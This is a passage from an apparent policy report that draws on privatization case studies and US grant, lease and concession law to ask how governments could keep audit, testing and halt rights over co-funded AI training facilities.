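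Simple targets can work. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite research finding that a maximum waiting time in British emergency departments reduced deaths by 14 per cent. That target got patients to a doctor sooner. Stockholm's target also rewarded speed, but only in getting an ambulance crew to the patient, and it did not cover the quality of the crew's judgement.

### Prisons that write their own reports

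Private prisons in Mississippi receive a fee for each occupied bed each day, so they earn more when inmates stay longer. But a parole board of five state employees, not the prisons, decides when inmates leave, by unanimous vote and under the same rules for every prison.

*Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee 2021) examines 26,593 prison sentences that began between 1996 and 2004. The state filled new private beds within two weeks, so an inmate's chance of going to a private prison depended partly on whether one opened or expanded during his sentence. Using that variation, Mukherjee estimates that private prison added 90 days to time served, with a plausible range of about 38 to 141 days.

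Private prisons could influence release because the board considers each inmate's conduct record, which prison staff help to write. In private prisons, 46 per cent of inmates had at least one recorded violation, compared with 18 per cent in public ones. After Mukherjee adjusted for differences between the inmates, a gap of 9 to 14 percentage points remained. This finding is less certain than the rest of the study because the conduct data start in 2000, after most of the prisons opened, so she couldn't use the openings to account for hidden differences between inmates. The additional violations might also reflect harsher conditions or more diligent reporting. Whatever the reason, the longer stays offset about 48 per cent of the expected savings.

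The Mississippi case resembles compute oversight more closely than the Stockholm case does. The state kept the formal decision but relied on records from a company with a financial interest in the outcome. An operator that rents out accelerators by the hour also earns more while a run continues, so a government that bases its halt decisions on the operator's incident reports should expect too few reports. Mukherjee recommends closer monitoring, such as committees that check whether prisons impose violations correctly. For compute, the checks would have to look for incidents that the operator didn't report.

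The corruption discussed earlier also occurred in this state, where the corrections commissioner was sentenced to nearly 20 years in prison for taking bribes to promote private contracting.

Mukherjee could not establish whether private prisons made inmates more likely to reoffend. Her estimates ranged from a 5.7 percentage point reduction in reoffending to a 9.1 point increase. Bayer and Pozen (2003), in *The Effectiveness of Juvenile Correctional Facilities*, found a clearer effect among 5,322 young people released from facilities in Florida between 1997 and 1999. Within a year, 57 per cent of those leaving for-profit facilities were guilty of a new offence. The rate was 5 to 7 points lower for comparable young people from state, county or nonprofit facilities.

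For-profit facilities cost about $11,600 less per release than state facilities and $6,100 less than nonprofit ones. But the savings over nonprofits disappeared once Bayer and Pozen included the cost of locking up reoffenders again, even without counting the harm to victims.

Florida did not assign the young people at random, and officials may have known things about them that the data do not show. Adjusting for criminal history, neighbourhood and many other factors reduced the gap by only 15 to 25 per cent, so it is less likely that hidden differences explain all of it. The Florida estimates also fall within Mukherjee's range, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

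Florida is especially relevant to audit rights because the state rated its facilities on reoffending and cost every year. But a rating affected a facility's income only if it was so bad that the state might stop using the facility, and the gap persisted. The nonprofits' good results also suggest that the profit motive matters more than private management itself. A nonprofit research institution that runs a co-funded computing facility may therefore behave more like a public operator than a commercial one.

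### Where private operation improved quality

Argentina's water supply is the best-known case of a privatization that improved health. In the 1990s about 30 per cent of the country's municipalities moved to private water companies. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) compared changes in child mortality in those municipalities with changes in municipalities that did not privatize. Privatization was associated with a fall in child mortality of about 8 per cent overall and 26 per cent in the poorest areas. The fall was in deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases, which dirty water spreads, and privatization was not associated with a fall in deaths from causes unrelated to water. Officials did not choose the municipalities at random, so something other than privatization could explain the results, but it would have to have affected the same diseases in the same places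 and years.

The contracts help explain the contrast with Stockholm. A regulator can count new connections and test water in a laboratory. A water company also gains a paying customer with each household it connects, and each leak it fixes saves water it can sell, so many of the improvements that protected health were also profitable. The private firms replaced public utilities that had underinvested for years, so the study shows that regulated private firms did better than neglected public ones. It does not show that private ownership is safer in general. The government cancelled the largest concession, in Buenos Aires, in 2006 and returned the service to state ownership.

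Quality can also improve when the contract does not specify it. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Bergman and colleagues (2016) studied Swedish elderly care between 1990 and 2009 and found that mortality fell when local authorities opened the service to private providers, which also increased competition. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that choice may explain why their own results differ. Families can avoid a care home with a bad reputation, but patients can't compare ambulance crews during an emergency such as a heart attack.

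Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson (2019) reviewed this literature in *Outsourcing Public Services* and grouped services by how hard it is to write contracts for them. Outsourcing generally did well on cost and quality when the contracting problems were mild. For harder services the results were mixed and, on balance, favoured public provision. This agrees with the theory, but few of the studies measure rare disasters, for which the best evidence comes from individual cases.

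### Railtrack and the Hatfield derailment

When Britain broke up its state railway in the 1990s, a new company called Railtrack took over the tracks, signals and stations. The government sold the company on the stock market in 1996. Railtrack owned the track but employed few of the people who maintained it, because separate firms had taken over that work. An economic regulator and the Health and Safety Executive's railway inspectors supervised Railtrack.

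On 17 October 2000 an express train from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield when a rail broke up beneath it. Four people died and more than seventy were injured. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had known for months that the rail was cracked and needed replacing, but trains were still crossing it at full speed. The regulator had warned Railtrack about the rising number of broken rails.

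Railtrack had a financial incentive to delay safety measures. It had to compensate train companies for delays, so it lost money as soon as it closed or slowed a line, but a cracked rail cost it nothing until it broke. An operator of co-funded compute that had to compensate its tenant for every interruption would have the same incentive to delay a safety shutdown.

After the crash, Railtrack couldn't tell which other rails were dangerous because it had no adequate record of the condition of its track. It imposed well over a thousand emergency speed limits, which disrupted services for months. A government that has the right to halt runs but can't tell which one is dangerous may similarly have to choose between stopping far too many and stopping none.

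Repair and compensation costs left the company dependent on public money. In October 2001 the government obtained a court order to put it into administration, a form of insolvency in which the trains kept running. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over a year later and soon brought maintenance back in-house.

*Rail Safety and Rail Privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) found no evidence that privatization made the railway more dangerous overall, and train accidents continued to decline. The state railway had disasters too, including the 1988 collision at Clapham that killed 35 people. Hatfield is better evidence about divided responsibility than about the overall effect of privatization on safety. Railtrack decided how the track was used, its contractors knew the most about the track's condition, and the inspectors depended on both for information.

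### Uranium enrichment and a conflict of interest

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium that Russia would dilute from 500 tonnes of bomb-grade material for use in power stations. The programme was meant to keep the material out of the wrong hands. The government assigned the purchases to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which was then state-owned. In 1998 it sold USEC to private investors for about $1.9 billion.

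The sale created a conflict of interest. USEC also enriched uranium in its own plants, and every Russian shipment replaced work those plants could have done. Joseph Stiglitz, an economic adviser to President Clinton, opposed the privatization partly for this reason. By 1999 the market price of enrichment had fallen below the price USEC had agreed to pay Russia. The company asked the government for financial help and threatened to resign as the purchasing agent.

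The government had the formal power to dismiss USEC at thirty days' notice or appoint additional agents, but USEC was the only American company that enriched uranium, and it had contracts with the power companies that would use the fuel. In 2002 the two sides agreed that USEC would stay on as agent. USEC promised to keep one of its plants running and to develop new enrichment technology, and it negotiated prices with Russia that followed the market more closely.

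The programme ended in 2013 after Russia had converted all 500 tonnes, enough for about 20,000 warheads. The contract achieved its main purpose, though it involved repeated disputes and government intervention. USEC filed for bankruptcy a few months later.

The operator of a computing facility could face a milder version of this conflict. If it had promised to reserve accelerators for government safety tests, each hour of testing during periods of high demand would be an hour it could not sell at the market price. The government could enforce the promise more easily if other facilities could run the same tests at short notice.

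### What decided the outcomes

| Service | What the government could measure | Pressure on the operator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm ambulances | Speed, staffing and equipment, but not the effect on survival | Auctions decided mainly by price | Faster and cheaper, with more deaths |
| Mississippi prisons | Occupied beds, but not whether discipline was fair | Payment per occupied bed | Longer stays and smaller savings |
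| Florida youth facilities | Reoffending | Only the worst risked losing their place | Cheaper, with more reoffending |
| Argentine water | Connections and water quality | Regulation, and income from new customers | Fewer child deaths |
| Swedish elderly care | Mortality, though it was hard to contract for | Competition between providers | Lower mortality |
| British railway track | Broken rails and delays, but not the condition of all track | Compensation for delays, and two regulators | A fatal derailment, then replacement |
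| Russian uranium purchases | Shipments and prices | A right of dismissal that was hard to use | Completed after repeated disputes |

Whether quality could be measured best distinguishes the cases, but measurement alone didn't determine their outcomes. Florida knew which facilities had high reoffending rates but didn't link payment to those rates. An audit right has the same weakness if a bad result has no consequences.

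Providers compete on what whoever chooses between them can see and cares about. In Stockholm the county chose the provider, and until 2011 it took the lowest bid. Even after the county gave quality a weight of 25 per cent, it had no good measure of what crews did for patients. In elderly care, competition seems to have improved the service itself. Competition between computing facilities would probably do little for safety, because developers choose the facility and most of the people a dangerous model could harm are not customers. Facilities might even compete by asking developers fewer questions.

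Independent inspectors were of limited help when they relied on the operator for information. Argentina's regulators had simple tests for clean water, but Britain's railway inspectors could hardly assess track whose owner did not know its condition. Mississippi's parole board didn't work for the prisons but relied on their records. An inspector therefore needs both independence from the operator and information that the operator has not selected.

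The threat of replacing an operator depends on whether the service can continue without it. When Stockholm dropped one private firm in its 2011 auction, two other firms and the public provider carried on. Replacing Railtrack took a year. The US government had the right to dismiss USEC at short notice, but replacing the company looked so difficult that the government negotiated instead.

Seven cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, and they differ in many other ways. But they suggest that a government should be wary of a deal in which one operator, which it can't replace, supplies all the evidence about its own conduct.

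### How far this carries over to training runs

Frontier training runs are far too few for the kind of study that exposed the problem in Stockholm, since a co-funded facility might host only a few large runs a year. Even a simple randomised trial would need about 190,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in mortality of that size.

A government could learn little from a clean safety record about how careful an operator is. Nobody knows the real accident probabilities, but suppose a facility hosts ten runs a year, with a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in each run under a careful operator and a 2 per cent chance under a careless one. The careful operator would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a serious accident, and the careless one would have a 13 per cent chance, so a clean decade would be less than three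 times as likely under the careful operator.

Railway regulators can partly solve this problem by counting broken rails, which sometimes cause derailments and are far more common. For a training run, the equivalent might be missed tests, security lapses or unexplained behaviour in intermediate versions of the model. Such a count would be useful only if someone other than the operator checked it. It would also be a less reliable guide to risk than broken rails are, because engineers have seen many broken rails cause accidents, whereas the worst outcomes of a training run may never have happened before. There is also no standard for a safe frontier model comparable to the known standard for clean water that Argentina's water companies could aim for.

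The threat of replacing an operator is weaker when the work is finished quickly. Stockholm's contracts came up for auction about every five years, and the research that revealed the higher mortality appeared more than a decade after the study period began. A training run may be over in months, so if a government can act only when the operator's contract comes up for renewal, the developer will already have finished the model and perhaps several successors. Contracts for training runs therefore need more conditions that apply during the work and can rely less on reputation or renewal.

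Nobody can repeat an ambulance visit, but a developer can save intermediate versions of a model during training for an independent tester to examine later. If the contract requires the developer to keep those versions and lets the government choose which ones to retest, testers can check some safety work that would otherwise be invisible. Retesting can show whether the developer's reported results were accurate, but it can't reveal a danger that neither side knows how to test for.

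Another difference is that in most of these services the government paid the operator, and so had some influence over it even when the contract was poor. At a co-funded facility, most of the operator's income may come from the developer. The operator would then have a stronger reason to please the developer than to alert the government, which suggests that the problem could be worse than in ambulance services or prisons.

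Staffing differences are a serious objection to using the ambulance study as an argument for public operation of AI facilities. Stockholm's private ambulance firms probably lost quality by paying less per hour and working their staff harder. Leading AI companies, however, can usually pay specialists more than a government can, so a public operator might well have the weaker team.

A private operator would more likely save on time than on wages. In the facility with 75,000 accelerators, a two-week pause for safety tests would cost about €24 million in lost hardware value alone. Unless the contract sets the length and scope of testing, the operator and the developer would both gain from cutting it short.

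## Conditions attached to grants

When a government funds compute through a grant, the recipient owns it. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the government buys specific rights and the recipient keeps the residual ones. The value of the specific rights depends on the terms of the award and on what officials can do if the recipient breaches them.

The US rules for federal grants are a good example to work from because they are public and cover every stage of a grant. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues them as 2 CFR 200. They apply to universities, charities and local governments, and an agency can choose to apply most of them to a company. Suppose the operator of the 75,000-accelerator facility received its €1 billion on these terms.

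### From the award to the clawback

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *2 CFR 200 Subpart D* (2025), the awarding agency must tell the recipient about every requirement and write it into the award, directly or by reference. The recipient also needs written approval before it changes the project's scope. Agencies can't add further approval requirements without consent from the White House Office of Management and Budget, so a term requiring approval before each large training run might need that consent.

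Agencies usually pay grants in advance, in small amounts as the recipient needs cash. For construction and for projects financed mostly by private money, reimbursement is the preferred method under the rules. The operator would spend first, claim its costs and normally be paid within 30 days. Under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency can also agree on a fixed sum and reduce it if the recipient leaves out some of the required activities. This allows payment by milestone, such as a finished building or a completed safety test.

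An agency may withhold payment if the recipient has broken a term of the grant or owes the government an overdue debt, but not merely because it has concerns. It must release the money once the recipient complies.

Recipients report on the goals and measures in the award. The rules discourage agencies from asking for information they don't need to judge performance, so an agency that wants reports of safety incidents should make safe operation one of the programme's goals.

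The audit right is stronger. Agency officials, inspectors general and the head of Congress's audit office may see any record relevant to the award, visit the site and interview staff. The recipient must keep its records for three years after its final financial report, and the audit right lasts as long as it keeps them. For equipment records, the three years start only when the recipient disposes of the equipment.

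But the audit right covers only recipients and the organisations to which they pass on part of the grant, so it doesn't cover a developer that rents computing time. Auditors could read the operator's usage logs but would have no right to test the developer's model. The rules also forbid agencies to demand other kinds of access, so an agency would probably have to make model testing one of the funded activities and require the operator to pass the duty on to its customers.

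If the recipient breaks a term, the agency first imposes extra conditions. For example, it can bar the recipient from starting the next phase of a project until the recipient shows acceptable results, which is the closest these rules come to a right to order a halt. If extra conditions can't fix the problem, the agency can withhold payments, reject the costs of the activity that broke the term, suspend or end the award, refuse further funding, or start proceedings to exclude the recipient from all federal awards. The agency must give the recipient a chance to object.

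None of these remedies is an order to stop work. During a suspension the recipient has to cover most new costs itself, and an operator whose tenant pays the bills can easily do that. Exclusion may be the most serious threat to a large cloud company, which could lose government business worth far more than one grant.

After the project ends, the agency can still reject costs based on a later audit and collect the money as a debt, provided it decides within the period for keeping records. This kind of clawback recovers money the recipient had no right to spend. The grant agreement would need a separate term to require repayment of the whole grant because of an unsafe training run years later.

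### The government's interest in the machines

A grant usually leaves the government with only the recipient's promises, and equipment is the main exception. Under *§ 200.313* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the recipient owns equipment bought with a grant, but its title is normally conditional. The recipient must use the equipment for the project's authorised purpose for as long as the project needs it, even after the payments stop. It must also take inventory of the equipment at least every two years, and it can't sell the equipment or pledge it to a lender without the agency's approval.

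The restriction on pledging matters for AI facilities because lenders often want the accelerators as security. An operator that needs a new loan halfway through the project has to ask for the agency's consent, and the agency can ask for something in return. However, the first lenders will probably insist on the agency's consent before construction starts, and if that consent is broad, the agency could no longer block later pledges.

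The authorised purpose can also serve as a restriction right. If the award defines that purpose as training models under an agreed safety plan, a run outside the plan breaches the condition on the recipient's title to the equipment. The recipient must also make the equipment available to other federally supported projects when this doesn't interfere with the original one. A safety institute could use that rule to request idle machines, but not machines a paying tenant is using.

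When the recipient no longer needs the equipment, the government is entitled to its original percentage of the current value. In the example, public money paid for about 32 per cent of the computing hardware. If the hardware loses its value evenly over five years, it is worth €1.24 billion after three, and the government's share is about €400 million. The government has no such claim on a unit worth $10,000 or less. A single accelerator may fall to that value years before a rack of 72 does, so the award should define whether the unit is the accelerator or the rack.

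An agency can give up its interest in the equipment at the start by letting the recipient keep the equipment with no further obligation. Even if the agency retains that interest, it is closer to a creditor's claim than to an owner's control, because the agency can't replace the operator or cancel a computing job.

### Leverage before and after payment

A recipient will compare the cost of obeying a condition with the money it could lose by refusing. Suppose the agency pays a €1 billion grant in five equal parts and asks for a thirty-day pause that would cost the recipient €100 million, and the recipient sees a one-in-twenty chance of having to repay money it has already received.

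Before the first payment, an operator that refuses to pause risks losing the whole €1 billion grant. After four payments, it could lose the last €200 million and expects to lose €40 million of what it has already received, so it still has reason to pause. After the fifth payment, it expects to lose only €50 million, and refusing costs less than pausing. These figures are invented, but whenever withholding money is easier than recovering it, the operator has less to lose by refusing as more of the grant is paid out.

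A construction grant runs out at about the time training begins, so the agency has little left to withhold if the operator breaches a safety condition. The agency could hold back one payment until the first large training run has passed its safety tests. The operator would have to borrow that amount in the meantime, and would probably ask for a larger grant to cover the interest.

A dispute over American climate grants shows how much it matters where grant money is held. In August 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) awarded $16 billion to five organisations. According to the National Law Review, it moved all of the money into Citibank accounts in their names and kept some oversight through agreements on the accounts. In March 2025, after the change of administration, the EPA announced that it was ending the grants, but a district court stopped it. The court's order also limited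 Citibank's power to move the money, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

An appeals court upheld that order by six votes to four in August 2026. *EPA climate grants* (Johansson, 2026) reports that by 3 December the Supreme Court had not decided whether to hear the case, and that a separate agreement kept the money frozen. Nearly 21 months after the termination notice, the agency couldn't take the money back and the recipients couldn't spend it.

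### The terminations of 2025

The EPA dispute was part of a much larger wave of grant terminations. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their existing grants within thirty days and to end or change them where appropriate. The federal court ruling in *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget* (Talwani, 2026) describes termination letters that often gave no reason except that the work no longer matched the agency's priorities. One letter ended an award of about $26 million for local food in Illinois schools.

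The letters relied on a clause that OMB added in 2020 and revised in 2024. The version in eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination* lets an agency end an award under the award's terms, as far as the law allows, if the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Twenty states, three governors and the District of Columbia asked the court what the clause meant. They had at least 1,180 active grants worth more than $5.39 billion.

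Judge Talwani ruled in July 2026 that agencies can't use the clause to end a grant solely because of priorities they adopted after awarding it. According to the National Law Review, the decision doesn't restore any money, and agencies can still change their priorities for future awards.

Recipients who had already lost their grants also had trouble finding the right court. Blank Rome's *Where Grant Litigation Stands After the Supreme Court’s Jurisdictional Ruling in NIH* explains that the Supreme Court split four to one to four on the question in August 2025. Under the deciding vote, district courts can review the guidance behind a termination, but claims over the terminated grant itself go to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. The boundary is still in dispute. Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* reported that in October 2026 appeal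 judges in Boston seemed to think a district court had been the right place for Harvard's case over more than $2 billion.

An agency can therefore cut off a grant quickly, and the recipient may have to wait years for compensation. That speed could help in an emergency, but mainly against recipients that depend on federal money, because termination does them the most damage. The operator in the example depends on its tenant's rent, so it would probably finish the run and sue later.

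Under Judge Talwani's reading, officials also can't use the clause to terminate a grant over a new AI capability that began to worry them only after the award, because that concern is a new priority. They would have a stronger case if safe operation had been a programme goal from the start, because they could then argue that the project no longer served its original purpose.

In May 2026, OMB proposed a rewrite of the grant rules, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), that would give agencies much wider powers to end awards. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, agencies could end an award whenever this was in their interest, judged by their priorities at the time of termination. AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule, reports in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed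 OMB Grants Rule* that Congress has barred OMB from completing it until 11 December 2026, and that some agencies are writing parts of it into their own policies.

A power to end grants at will would cover unforeseen dangers and come close to a residual right over the public money. It would also make it easier for the government to hold up the company. After 2025, a company offered a safety-conditioned grant has good reason to ask for early payment and narrow grounds for termination, and granting either request would weaken the government's leverage.

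### The CHIPS Act as first written

Congress attached more demanding conditions to the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion to subsidise semiconductor factories. For ten years after the award, a recipient could not materially expand its chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Commerce Department limited expansion to 5 per cent for advanced factories and 10 per cent for factories making older kinds of chip. Recipients also had to avoid joint research and licensing deals on sensitive technologies with certain foreign organisations. A company that broke these limits could have to repay the whole grant.

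The department added profit sharing for companies that received more than $150 million. If a project earned well above its forecast, the company would pay back part of the excess, up to 75 per cent of the grant. The department paid in instalments as companies reached construction and production milestones, and could demand money back if a project missed its target dates.

These terms avoid several weaknesses of the uniform rules. Recipients had to report planned expansions in advance, the limit was a number, the penalty was repayment of the full grant, and the duty continued for years after the payments ended. A compute grant could copy this design by requiring notice of any training run above a set size and full repayment if the developer skipped an agreed test.

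The comparison is less encouraging on speed and visibility. Expanding a factory takes years and is visible in satellite images, whereas a developer can complete a training run in months without changing how the building looks. The conditions also depended on the government's willingness to keep them. In 2025, as part of a deal for Intel shares, it dropped the profit-sharing and clawback terms on money it had already paid the company. The original terms did not govern how the finished chips were used.

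### March-in rights

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 has a much longer record. It allowed universities, nonprofits and small businesses to own the patents on inventions they made with federal money, and President Reagan extended the policy to larger companies in 1983. Critics feared that owners would leave inventions unused or exploit them against the public interest. Congress therefore gave agencies a march-in right, an idea that had appeared in President Kennedy's 1963 patent policy. This right lets the funding agency require the owner to license the invention to someone else, or grant the licence itself.

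An agency can march in if the owner isn't taking effective steps to bring the invention into use, if health or safety needs remain unmet, if the owner fails to meet public-use requirements in federal regulations, or if it breaks a duty to manufacture in the United States. A decision based on non-use or public-use requirements can't take effect until the owner has exhausted its appeals.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided seven well-documented petitions between 1997 and 2023, and refused all of them.

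| Decided | Product | Complaint | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | CellPro's device for separating stem cells | A patent dispute could remove it from the market | The patent's licensee was developing its own device, and patients could use CellPro's until then |
| 2004 | Norvir, an HIV drug | Price increase | The drug was widely available, and pricing was a matter for Congress |
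| 2004 | Xalatan, a glaucoma drug | Higher price than abroad | As for Norvir |
| 2010 | Fabrazyme, for a rare genetic disease | Shortage | No other maker could win approval soon enough to help |
| 2013 | Norvir | Price | As in 2004 |
| 2016 | Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug | Price | The drug was available to patients |
| 2023 | Xtandi | Price | The drug was available, and the process would take too long for the patent life left |

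Five of the seven complaints concerned price. The NIH held that a drug on sale to patients was in use under the Act, however much it cost. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed guidance that would have let agencies consider price, but left office without completing it.

Supporters of the right argue that it can work without anyone using it. The CellPro case is some evidence for this, because while the NIH was considering the petition, the patent's owner and licensee agreed to let CellPro's device stay on the market until a replacement was approved. Companies also lobbied hard against the 2023 proposal, which suggests they thought the right mattered. But the right deters owners only if they believe the agency might act, and drug companies learned from the refusals that a high price alone would not lead it to do so. The right probably deters owners from shelving an invention or cutting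 off patients, but does little about prices.

In August 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Harvard that his department was starting the march-in process over the university's federally funded patents. No agency had exercised the right before then. This first serious move from inside the government came during the administration's wider conflict with Harvard and had little to do with unmet needs. Developers fear that a halt right would be misused in a similar way.

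The refusals of 2010 and 2023 are the most relevant to training runs, because in both cases the remedy would have arrived too late. A right to halt a training run would also come too late if it took effect only after a full hearing and appeal. Bayh-Dole offers little help with AI models, because it covers patentable inventions made under agreements for research or development, and a grant to build a data centre probably isn't such an agreement.

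### Free computing time in Britain

Some governments give away computing time instead of money. In Britain, the government programme Sovereign AI invests in companies and also gives selected startups access to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard and Dawn.

Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* requires applicants to do substantive AI research and development in the United Kingdom. Assessors then judge their strategic relevance to the country, plans for growth, technical quality and need for computing power. Successful companies undergo due diligence and must obey all applicable laws, including copyright law.

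The published offer contains no terms on the safety of training runs, such as requirements to test a model for dangerous abilities, report incidents or accept a pause. The government does seek safety work, listing "trust and assurance" as a priority research area and offering contracts through a related procurement scheme for ways to manage the risks of AI agents. Individual award agreements could contain stricter terms, but a startup deciding whether to apply would see only a duty to obey the law.

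The gap matters less while the awards are small. An earlier version of Sovereign AI's offer capped each startup at one million GPU hours, enough to run 1,000 GPUs for about six weeks. The facility in the example would use that many hours in just over 13 hours of operation, so one award is too small to train a frontier model from scratch. A startup could still use the award to adapt an existing model for a dangerous purpose, which takes far less compute.

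A grant of free computing time gives the government longer-lasting leverage than a cash grant, because the recipient gets the benefit hour by hour until the final hours are used. The government would only need to add a safety condition to the grant, which an administrator could enforce by closing the recipient's account.

Britain already offers larger subsidies in return for stronger conditions in another grant programme. The Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, which pays for datasets and automated laboratories, normally covers up to half the cost of a commercial project. It will consider up to 70 per cent if the project would not otherwise go ahead, the applicant asks for no more than necessary, and other firms get broad and enforceable access. A compute programme could similarly offer more hours or a larger grant to developers that accept testing and a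 right to pause.

### How far a condition can reach

An American agency can impose only conditions that Congress has authorised, which may limit safety terms more than any constitutional rule. A comment letter published by the California Attorney General's Office (2026) objects to OMB's proposed rewrite on this basis, arguing that OMB can't impose sweeping conditions on grants across the government. An agency could expect the same objection if it added a halt right to a programme that Congress created only to expand computing capacity.

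Under the Constitution's spending clause, conditions on federal money for state governments must also be clear when the state accepts them. According to K-12 Dive, Judge Talwani's decision rested partly on this clause. A state university that hosts a co-funded facility could use this rule to challenge a vague duty to "operate safely".

The best-known limit on grant conditions concerns speech. Congress had required organisations that received HIV and AIDS funding to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. It held that the government may choose which activities to fund, but may not use the funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. In 2020, the Court declined to extend this protection to the American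 groups' foreign affiliates. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it had accepted a ban on abortion counselling within federally funded family planning projects because doctors remained free to give that advice elsewhere.

Most conditions on a training run would pass this test. For example, a duty to test every model trained at the funded facility, or to pause a run there, defines what the government is paying for. A duty to declare support for AI regulation would fail. Terms that stop a developer from publishing its own research are riskier, especially if they cover work it does elsewhere. Courts have not settled how far training a model counts as speech.

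AOSI doesn't prevent every condition that reaches beyond the funded project. The CHIPS Act restricted what recipients could build overseas, but the restriction covered factories rather than opinions, and Congress wrote it into the law. A government worried that developers will move a halted run to another site could similarly require them to apply the pause at all their sites. In the United States, the government would need clear authority from Congress to do this, and the developer itself would have to sign the agreement.

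## Site leases and concessions

A government that provides a site can keep its leverage longer than one that pays a grant, because the operator needs the site for as long as it runs the facility. How much the government can enforce depends partly on the kind of contract. A lease mainly governs what the tenant does with the property, while a concession also obliges the operator to meet a standard of performance for the public over a fixed period.

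In the 75,000-accelerator example, suppose the government's €1 billion pays for the land, the building and the power connection, and the government hands all three to the operator for ten years. The private partners buy the computing hardware for €3.1 billion and cover the remaining €0.4 billion.

### How a concession divides control

In a concession, the government sets performance standards, such as a limit on how often a road may be closed, and the operator decides how to meet them. Inspectors check the results, and the government deducts money from its payments to the operator when the results fall short. Deductions wouldn't work in the example because the operator's income comes from its tenant. The government would need fines, backed by a bond or a bank guarantee.

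Step-in rights deal with emergencies. The British Treasury's *Standardisation of PFI Contracts* (2007), a set of standard terms for privately financed public services, lets a public authority take over part of a service if it reasonably believes there is a serious risk to health, safety, property or the environment. The authority doesn't have to prove that the contractor broke the contract. The contractor still receives its full payment during the takeover, minus the authority's costs if the contractor was in breach.

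The Treasury's step-in right is a good model for a halt right, because officials can act on a reasonable belief and dispute the cost later. But the Treasury designed it mainly to keep services running. A hospital can bring in other cleaners at short notice, whereas officials who enter a data centre to stop one training run would need administrator access to its scheduling software, arranged in advance.

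Lenders add a delay to termination. They often finance most of the construction and rely on income from the contract for repayment, so they usually insist on a direct agreement with the government. This agreement requires the government to warn them before it terminates the contract and give them time to fix the default or find another operator. This can take months, and a training run might finish first. The government therefore needs a right to pause training runs while the lenders are still deciding what to do.

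Termination payments can make the final remedy very expensive. Suppose the private partners in the example still owe their lenders €1 billion after three years. If the government ends the contract by choice, it repays that debt and pays investors another €1 billion for their lost returns. If it ends the contract because of the operator's breach, it pays only what a replacement operator would bid, say €1.2 billion. It gets the whole facility either way. If a court later decides there was no breach, the government owes the extra €800 million, so even a 30 per cent chance of losing in court adds €240 million to the expected cost. Officials who suspect careless safety work but can't prove it would have good reason not to terminate.

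Change-in-law clauses determine who pays when new legislation raises the operator's costs. Under the Treasury's terms, the contractor bears much of the cost of laws that affect businesses generally, while the authority pays for laws aimed at the project or its type of service. A later AI safety law that applied only to large training facilities would probably fall into the second group, so taxpayers would have to compensate the operator for the cost of complying. A compute concession can avoid this by assigning the cost of future AI safety rules to the operator in the original contract.

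The operator normally returns the asset in an agreed condition at the end of the term. A returned road or water network has decades of use left, but in the example only the site and its power connection would still be valuable.

### What Executive Order 14141 required

The closest precedent for attaching AI safety terms to a public site is US Executive Order 14141, which lasted about six months. President Biden signed it on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three federal sites for data centres capable of training frontier models. Winning bidders would own what they built and pay all the costs, including a market price for the land. They would aim to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

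Bidders had to describe the frontier training they planned and the security measures they proposed. The order then told the two departments to put these conditions, among others, in the leases or related contracts:

- Lessees had to follow government-approved standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The standards had to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as well as buildings and equipment.
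- Owners or operators of the data centres had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body in the Commerce Department. Its purpose was to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of national-security and other significant risks.
- Lessees had to work with the government on recurring assessments of what models developed on the sites meant for national security.
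- Lessees had to report who was investing in the facilities and in the models running there, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk.

The Defense Department also had a year to write rules protecting computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaking them. The Energy Department was to impose substantively the same rules on its own sites, as far as the law allowed.

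The evaluation condition was unusually broad. It covered any model developed, acquired, modified, run or stored at the site, and any model involved in work done there, so a company couldn't avoid it by training a model elsewhere and bringing it to the site later.

But the condition was weak as an audit right. The order set no deadline for an evaluation, no standard for a model to meet, and no consequence for a bad result. A memorandum of understanding is often not legally binding, although a department could have made signing and following it a condition of the lease. The instructions to the departments also applied only "as appropriate" and within their existing legal powers. The order's section on federal sites gave the government no express right to halt a training run.

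The order also had a gap where a developer was only a tenant. It applied these terms only to private companies that had a contract with one of the two departments, and a developer renting from the winning bidder wouldn't necessarily have had one. The developer's models would still have been subject to evaluation, so the owner might have had to cooperate in testing a model it couldn't access.

### The leases that followed

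President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, which also launched an initiative to support qualifying projects with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives or off-take agreements (Federal Register, 2025). The new order did not carry over the evaluation memorandum. The government was therefore prepared to give companies more financial help while asking for less information about their models.

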